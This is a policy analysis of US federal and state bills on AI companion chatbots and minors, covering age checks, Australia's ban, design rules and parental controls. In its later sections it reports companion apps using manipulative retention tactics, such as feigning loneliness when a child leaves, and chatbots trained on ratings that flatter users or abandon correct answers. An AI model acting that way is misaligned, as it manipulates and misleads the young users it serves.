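A duty of care lets a regulator act against harmful features that Congress did not anticipate. Suppose a law requires an app to tell users that a chatbot is not human and to suggest a break after three hours. A company that displays both messages complies with that law, even if it knows from its own data that late-night notifications are keeping 13-year-olds awake. Under a duty of care, it would also have to consider whether the notifications could foreseeably harm those children and take reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

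That flexibility is also the main reason for opposing it. Companies cannot know in advance what a court will find reasonable, so they may remove lawful material to protect themselves. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA would let the government label speech protected by the First Amendment dangerous to minors. In *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026), Bos of NetChoice similarly objected to federal officials having "a bigger say over what kids can read".

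KOSA's sponsors answer that they are targeting design. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, presents the duty as protection against predators and addictive features. Some design choices, such as sending notifications, are easy to separate from speech. Recommending one dieting video after another is harder to separate, because the harm comes through what the videos contain. Conway faced the same difficulty in Garcia's lawsuit.

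The dispute began before the hearing. In 2024 the Senate passed a version of KOSA with a duty of care by 91 to 3, and the House never voted on it. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who sponsors KOSA with Marsha Blackburn, called the revised House version "dead in the Senate". Before the House vote, Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identified the duty of care as the main difference between the chambers. After the vote, Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described the competing Senate measure as a challenge. Birnbaum reported that the chambers planned to negotiate in the fall.

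KOSA might not cover a standalone companion app even if the Senate's version became law. Cruz said it would apply to social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming, and did not list chatbots. The bill would more easily cover a chatbot inside Instagram, because Instagram is a social media platform. Character.AI could argue that exchanging messages with software is different from using a messaging app.

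The chambers are closer to agreement on chatbots. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported that the package included the SAFE BOTs Act in committee. That act would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and to advise a break after three hours of continuous chatting, and it would bar them from posing as licensed professionals. The House revised the package before passing it, so the final terms may differ. The committee version's rules resemble California's, and many senators have supported similar disclosures in the GUARD Act. But if leaders insist on negotiating everything as one package, the dispute over social media could also delay chatbot rules on which the chambers mostly agree.

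By early December there were no reports of a Senate floor vote on any of these bills.

| Bill | What it covers | Main requirements | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Companions; some rules for all chatbots | Age verification; no companions for under-18s | On the Senate calendar since 11 May |
| CHATBOT Act | Services whose main function is a chatbot | Family accounts for under-13s; parental consent for teenagers | Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
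| Youth AI Privacy Act | Chatbots used by minors | No advertising to minors; limits on memory | Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
| SAFE KIDS Act | AI chatbots | Published policies on foreseeable risks to children | Introduced in June |
| Kim-Husted bill | Companion chatbots | Parental safeguards; no romance with children | Announced in July |
| KOSA | Social media, games, messaging and streaming | Duty of care; protective default settings | Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
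| AI toy bill | Toys with built-in AI | A study and a joint action plan | Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
| House KIDS Act | Online platforms and chatbots | Disclosure and break reminders in the committee version; no duty of care | House passed it in June |

### State laws in 2026

State legislators acted without waiting for these negotiations. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described them in June as filling a gap left by Congress. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reported that by August they had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. Most state bills never become law, so that number is a better measure of legislators' interest in the issue than of how much they have regulated chatbots.

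Oregon passed SB 1546, which builds on California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must disclose that a companion is artificial, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and give minors extra protection. Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation. Washington, Cantwell's home state, passed HB 2225, which takes effect on the same day. It goes further than SB 243 on emotional dependence by prohibiting manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, such as a companion pretending to feel lonely or abandoned when a child wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that several popular apps used tactics of this kind.

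The Michigan bill, like the one Newsom vetoed, would go further still. Michigan's two-year legislative session ends in December 2026, and if the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to start again in January.

A company that operates nationally must therefore follow several definitions and sets of rules. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, warned that this patchwork would complicate compliance without protecting children well. The laws passed so far overlap much, so a company could meet many requirements by applying the strictest version everywhere. That would become harder if one state banned companions for minors while another allowed them with a parent's permission.

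### Who gets to make the rules?

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. At the January hearing, Cantwell urged her colleagues not to stop the states from acting while Congress decided what to do. She had fought with Cruz over preemption the previous summer.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate and rewrote it as a condition for states to receive a share of new federal broadband money. He then agreed with Blackburn on a five-year version that exempted child safety laws, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics saw that condition as a way to challenge almost any rule a company found expensive. Blackburn abandoned the compromise and, with Cantwell's support, proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99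 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, with Cruz voting in favour.

On 11 December 2025, five weeks before the hearing, President Trump tried again to limit state AI laws with an executive order. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. This one set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law to preempt them. The draft was to leave state child safety laws in place, but that exemption did not apply to the lawsuits.

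In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for Congress that put protecting children first. It supported tools for parents and features to reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm, but warned against open-ended liability, a common objection to a duty of care. Under the recommendations, states could still enforce "generally applicable" child protection laws against AI. A ban on child sexual abuse material clearly fits that description, but SB 243 fits less well because it applies only to chatbots. This protection for state laws therefore seems narrower than the one in the December order.

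The two main Senate bills on chatbots would leave states considerable room to set their own rules. The GUARD Act would preserve any state law at least as protective as its own rules. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would override state laws only where they conflict with it. It explicitly allows states to give "greater protection to children", although its sponsor, Cruz, had wanted to suspend state AI laws a year earlier.

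However, the wording may not protect stronger state laws for teenagers. The CHATBOT Act defines a child as someone under 13 and calls those aged 13 to 17 teens. Read literally, the provision protecting stronger state laws covers only the younger group. If a state banned companions for everyone under 18, a company could argue that the ban conflicts with a federal law allowing a 15-year-old to use a chatbot with a parent's consent. The state could answer that the bill sets conditions for using chatbots and does not give teenagers a right to them. The sponsors could settle the matter by adding "and teens" to the provision.

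A broader threat to state laws appeared in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. The draft would override state AI laws. It would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. This duty would not cover harm to children. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe.

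The negotiators had not published a text, so the bill's effect on companion laws would depend on its final wording. If the bill overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk, SB 243 would survive. If it overrode state AI laws generally, it could remove the companion rules in California, New York, Oregon and Washington without replacing them, unless the senators added an exemption or also passed a chatbot bill.

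### How much came from the hearing?

Very little of this can be confidently traced to the January hearing. New York's and California's laws, the FTC's study and the GUARD Act all came before it. Michigan legislators had introduced their bill before Radesky mentioned it, and the House was already working on its own child safety bills.

The CHATBOT Act is the most plausible exception. Cruz introduced it 103 days after chairing the hearing, and what he heard there may have persuaded him. But he and Schatz were already working together on KOSMA, and by April there had been two other hearings on chatbots, several lawsuits and a widely reported settlement. The sponsors' summary of the bill cites reports of self-harm, emotional dependency and sexual content, and does not mention the January witnesses.

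Bereaved parents probably did more than the January hearing to bring about the August votes. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reported that a parents' rally in May led Cruz to promise publicly that his committee would advance the bills. Parents, none of whom had testified in January, also sat in the room on 5 August holding pictures of their children.

Some of the witnesses' ideas appear in the bills. Twenge suggested a minimum age of 16 or 18 for companion apps, and the GUARD Act would set it at 18, but Hawley had chosen that age before she spoke. Radesky wanted limits on features that keep children engaged, and the CHATBOT Act would turn off rewards and notifications by default. Her comparison with hospital investigations has had less influence. Neither bill as introduced would require a rapid review after a child's death or give investigators a new power to demand the full conversation.

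## Would age limits, design rules or parental controls work?

Design rules are the most promising of these safeguards, because some of them would protect a child even if the company doesn't know the child's age and the parents aren't watching. Age limits and parental controls are easier to write into law, but Australia's first months with a social media ban and parents' low use of existing tools suggest that both would leave many children unprotected.

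### The case for an age limit

Twenge wanted a minimum age of 16 or 18 for companion apps. With such a limit, nobody has to decide which replies would make a lonely 14-year-old dependent, because no 14-year-old should have an account. A limit also helps parents who want to say no but worry that their child will be the only one left out.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that lawmakers should present bans on AI companions as product recalls. A carmaker can sell a recalled model again after fixing the defect. Under the same approach, companies could offer companion apps to minors again after showing that the apps were safe.

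Ambrose's Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which has received money from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposes bans. Ambrose argues bans would cut young people off from support that safe chatbots can provide at any hour. More than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals, and one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice.

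Those figures show that teenagers need help, but they don't show that companions provide it. In the safety test that Wei described to the House, companions handled teenagers' emergencies far worse than general-purpose chatbots did. Ambrose also overstates the scope of California's AB 1064, writing that it would have banned companion chatbots for everyone under 18. The bill would have banned only those foreseeably capable of certain harms.

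Child-safety groups answer that families cannot manage the risks alone. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* argues that technology is "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility". The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026) compares chatbots to toys, which parents expect someone to have tested before they are sold. Its answer to Ambrose is to make the chatbots children use safer, through safety standards and legal liability, rather than ban them.

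### How accurate are age checks?

An age limit depends on age assurance, which means any method of establishing how old a user is. Asking for a date of birth is the weakest method, because a child can type in any year. A company can also:

- check an identity document, usually by comparing it with a selfie
- estimate age from a face, using software trained on photographs of people of known ages
- infer age from behaviour, such as the times of day when someone is active
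- rely on a signal from the user's phone, which a parent has set up

ChatGPT infers age from behaviour and account details, according to Ambrose. It moves users who seem to be minors to a filtered version, which adults moved by mistake can leave by taking a selfie. A mistake is therefore less disruptive for an adult than it would be under the GUARD Act, which would bar people from using AI companions until they proved their age.

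Ambrose cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, which sells face-scanning software. A 2025 Australian government trial reported that face scans were 92% accurate for people aged 18 or over.

Suppose an app for adults has a million users, including 100,000 teenagers under 18, and it scans everyone. At Yoti's rate of 0.7%, 700 of the teenagers would pass as adults. If the software also wrongly judged 8% of the adults to be under 18, it would block 72,000 of them until they proved their age another way. About four in ten of the people it blocked would be adults.

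The two rates come from different tests. Yoti counts a teenager as correctly classified if its software estimates their age as under 21. To match Yoti's 99.3% rate, the app would have to turn away everyone who looked younger than 21, including most of its 18- to 20-year-old users. If it turned away only people who looked under 18, it would block fewer adults but let in many more 17-year-olds.

Children in Australia report much worse results. In a commercial survey covered by AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned, and close to half of those said they could pass as over 16. If the app in the example scanned only 31,000 of its 100,000 teenagers and half of those scanned passed, about 84,500 would keep their accounts. More than four-fifths of those would never have been scanned, so better scanning software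 would not have stopped them.

### What happened in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies that fail to take these steps face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reported that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch YouTube and use some other services without logging in.

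Half of the children who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another common reason was that the account listed the child as 16 or older (37%), and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and 11% had help from a parent. Children could choose more than one reason.

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms also let under-16s repeat the same check until they got the result they wanted. Repeated attempts can weaken even a fairly accurate check. If a 14-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time and each attempt were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The real figure would probably be lower because the software checks the same face each time, but better lighting or make-up might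 help the child pass.

Other figures make the ban look more successful. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) cited the regulator's finding that account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. These numbers probably come from the regulator's separate survey of parents, who do not always know what their children use. Meta (2026) said it had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June. That is a count of accounts rather than children, and some children had opened new ones.

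The survey offers some support for the argument that a ban helps parents say no. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with other families fell from 23% to 17%. But among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who did not know about it rose from 23% to 33%. If a ban on AI companions had the same effect, more children might talk to chatbots without their parents knowing.

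Children did not report using AI chatbots significantly more often after the social media ban. This is only weak evidence that banning one technology will not push children towards the other, because most of them were still on social media and had little reason to look for a replacement.

A companion ban might be easier to enforce in one respect. A chatbot that remembers a user generally needs an account, so fewer children could use it without logging in. But a determined teenager could switch to a small foreign app or run a free model on a home computer, probably without having to prove their age.

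eSafety said in its summary of the survey that it was too early to judge whether the ban would achieve its aims. More than 140 academics have opposed the law because they would rather make platforms redesign their products to be less addictive, according to Pursuit's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*.

### Privacy and free speech

The Australian government compared its social media ban to minimum drinking ages, iTnews reported in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is a fair answer to the complaint that some teenagers break the rules. It works less well for privacy, because a bartender checks an identity card and hands it back, while a website may keep a copy.

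Hackers have already obtained such copies. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord said a breach at a supplier might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to settle disputes about their age. A law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to delete the documents after a check, or to use an outside checker that tells the app only whether a user is old enough, though people would still have to trust the checker.

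Civil liberties groups also object to bills that do not formally require age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the CHATBOT Act would push companies to check ages anyway, because they could be liable if they had reason to believe a user was a minor. EFF expects some companies to ask for government identification and others to scan faces. NetChoice made a similar argument against KOSMA.

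Critics object on free-speech grounds that an age limit keeps minors, and adults who cannot or will not identify themselves, from lawful conversation. In the United States, the strength of this objection depends largely on what the chatbot talks about. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. It reasoned that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that the law burdened adults only incidentally.

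In 2011, however, the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that minors have free-speech rights and that a state cannot restrict ideas merely because it thinks them unsuitable for children. The Texas case is the closer precedent for chatbots that have erotic conversations. If a court treats chatbot replies as speech, the video game case is closer for those that discuss loneliness, fantasy and homework. In Garcia's lawsuit, Conway left open whether the replies are speech.

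Requiring a parent's permission does not protect a law from constitutional challenges. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called the CHATBOT Act an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive such challenges when many state laws have not.

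Age checks for erotic features alone would be on firmer legal ground than checks for every companion chatbot, and would have wider support. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, notes that parents, both political parties and even pornography companies agree that minors should not have unlimited access to sexually explicit material.

Australia's social media ban faces a free-speech challenge too. Reddit's lawyer told the High Court in November 2026 that the ban was a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Australia's constitution protects only political communication, and only by implication, so the case will be a poor guide to how American judges would treat a ban on companion chatbots.

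### What design rules would require

Radesky mostly wanted to change the product rather than keep children away from it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the same choice in Congress between the SAFE BOTs Act, which sets rules for how chatbots behave, and the GUARD Act, which restricts who may use them. It prefers the first approach. So does EPIC, a privacy group whose *People-First Chatbot Bill* would hold companies responsible for chatbots as products without outlawing them. Even Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* supports some design rules, including a ban on gamified rewards for minors.

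A ban on chatbots claiming to be human is the simplest of these rules. A developer would have to train the chatbot to answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether it is human, check its replies for false claims and stop personas from overriding the rule. A child may ask a pirate character whether he is a real pirate as part of the game, so the developer would also need to decide when a question is sincere. The rule would prevent deception, but it would do little for children who become attached to a chatbot even though they know it is software.

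A ban on romantic role play with minors would address attachment more directly. The chatbot could still explain *Romeo and Juliet* or advise a 15-year-old on asking someone to a dance, but it could not act as the user's boyfriend or girlfriend. Developers would need software that can tell these conversations apart, and a way to know or estimate the user's age. A company could avoid estimating ages by turning off romantic role play for everyone who had not proved they were an adult.

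A regulator could test both rules in much the same way that ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI, but with better controls:

1. Open accounts for fictional teenagers of different ages.
2. Hold hundreds of conversations, some lasting weeks, in which the supposed teenager flirts, asks whether the chatbot is real or changes the subject to homework.
3. Have reviewers who don't know which company made the chatbot score each reply against a written definition.
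4. Count wrongly refused homework questions as well as forbidden replies.
5. Repeat the test with new, secret scripts whenever the company changes its model.

Even a large test cannot prove that a chatbot never breaks a rule. If testers see no failures in 1,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. In an app with a million conversations a day, that could mean nearly 3,000 failures a day. A workable law would therefore set a maximum failure rate, or punish companies for ignoring known failures, instead of requiring zero failures.

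Colorado legislators argued over a looser standard in their chatbot bill, HB 1263, which referred to "technically feasible" measures without defining the phrase. Senator Dylan Roberts complained that this and other changes were "basically allowing the tech companies to write the rules for themselves", the Denver Gazette reported. Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, testified about the bill before a Senate committee, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

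### Why engagement is hard to define

Radesky's third target, engagement optimisation, is much harder to regulate because people also return to products that help them. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, and the second explains algebra better and also keeps teenagers on it 8% longer. If the company released the second version, a regulator could not tell from usage figures alone whether the company had improved its tutoring or exploited its users.

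Training a chatbot on users' ratings can teach it to flatter them, even if the developer never planned this. A ban that applied only when a company intended to increase engagement would miss such flattery. Banning anything that increases engagement would also cover good teaching.

Lawmakers could instead prohibit particular features. Colorado's law bans points or rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to Ambrose, and a regulator can check for these by using the app. A regulator can also test for the guilt-inducing farewells that Washington bans, because researchers have already measured how chatbots reply when users say goodbye. But companies could invent tactics that no law lists. A regulator would then need to see internal documents, such as the goals engineers set in training and the results they used to choose between versions of the chatbot.

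Sycophancy raises the same difficulty. A California bill, SB 1119, would forbid "excessively sycophantic" responses, and a New York bill would ban features that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy". Ambrose objects that what one user considers polite, another may consider flattery, and that people like affirming chatbots even when the chatbots give bad advice. The first objection supports a narrower definition, which a regulator could base on, for example, how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The second is a poor reason to leave flattery unregulated, because if people prefer bad advice that flatters them, competition will not remove it.

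Design rules face free-speech challenges too, though courts have upheld some. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely allowed California to restrict personalised feeds for minors, but blocked a rule about hiding like counts on posts. A limit on notifications would probably be easier to defend than a ban on flattery, because the ban would regulate what the chatbot says.

### Do parents use parental controls?

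NetChoice wants Congress to leave these decisions to families and to promote existing tools through public campaigns and parent-teacher groups. The best argument for this approach is that children differ. One 13-year-old may use a chatbot to write fantasy stories while another stays up until 3 a.m. confiding in it. Their parents may know this, but a national rule would treat both children the same.

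Few parents have used parental controls on social media. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snapchat's owner, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about 400,000 teenagers' accounts were linked to a parent's through the app's Family Center. That was about 2% of Snapchat's around 20 million teenage users in the United States. *The Washington Post* reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022.

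Schatz told the January hearing that "most parents are powerless against these algorithms" and said controls offered by companies were no substitute for legislation, NTD reported. Radesky's proposals also put most of the burden on companies.

Three months later Schatz sponsored the CHATBOT Act, which relies heavily on parental controls. The two positions are compatible because the bill would make the controls mandatory and set them to their most protective level by default. The controls would apply even if a parent never opened the settings page, so the low take-up on Snapchat is weaker evidence against this bill than against NetChoice's approach. Parents would still have to consent, and some might click through the request without thinking.

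Ambrose suggests making the job easier with a "child flag", which a parent would set once on a child's phone or tablet. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it, and adults would not have to show identification. This is a sensible addition for families who use it, but it would not help a child with a second-hand phone that nobody had set up.

### When a parent is the wrong person to tell

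Under the CHATBOT Act, a parent with a family account could read everything the child wrote. EFF objects that companies would have to build the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. It also warns that the stored conversations would attract hackers, as well as lawyers in family disputes.

Letting parents read chatbot conversations could harm teenagers whose parents are a danger to them. A gay 15-year-old whose father has threatened to throw him out may ask a chatbot the questions he cannot ask at home, and a girl whose stepfather hits her may tell a chatbot before she tells a teacher. The adult they fear could hurt them over what he reads, and if they know he can read it, they may say nothing to anyone.

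Keeping every conversation secret can leave parents unaware that their child is in danger, as the Raines learned when they read their son's messages after his death. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, don't let parents read a teenager's chats, but the company may alert them if it detects signs of serious danger. A law could adopt this approach for older teenagers and let a trained reviewer contact a crisis service instead of the parent when a conversation suggests abuse at home. That would protect more teenagers than giving parents full transcripts would, though it would depend on the company detecting the danger correctly.

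### Which chatbots would the law cover?

All these safeguards depend on which products a law covers. A law limited to products sold as companions would not protect teenagers who confide in ChatGPT, and IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that people often use general-purpose services in companion-like ways.

States define companion chatbots differently. According to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*, most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Nearly all the laws exempt bots for business or other narrow purposes.

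Ambrose thinks broad definitions burden products that pose little risk of dependence. An earlier bill by Husted would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Siri, although none of them is designed as a companion. Ambrose prefers the version that Husted introduced with Kim in July, which sorts chatbots into tiers. Tiers make sense for a shop's returns assistant but work less well for ChatGPT, because someone can use it for homework help and later confide in it.

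The definition of a companion chatbot matters more for an age limit than for a rule against romantic role play with minors. An age limit on every chatbot would prevent children from using them for homework help, so supporters need a narrow definition, which leaves out general-purpose chatbots. The role-play rule can apply to every chatbot because it wouldn't interfere with homework help.

Companies have a financial interest in these definitions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported on bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled Oregon's new law but were easier on companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could benefit Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue, and some applied the rules for children only when a company was certain or nearly certain that the user was a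 minor.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The similar wording suggests coordination but does not show that Google wrote the exemptions.

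The exemption for chatbots within other services is hard to justify as child protection. A 13-year-old can become as attached to a chatbot inside a social media app as to a standalone one, and may find it sooner because the app is already on the phone. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which campaigned for a different bill in Hawaii, feared that legislators would pass such laws, believe they had fixed the problem and move on.
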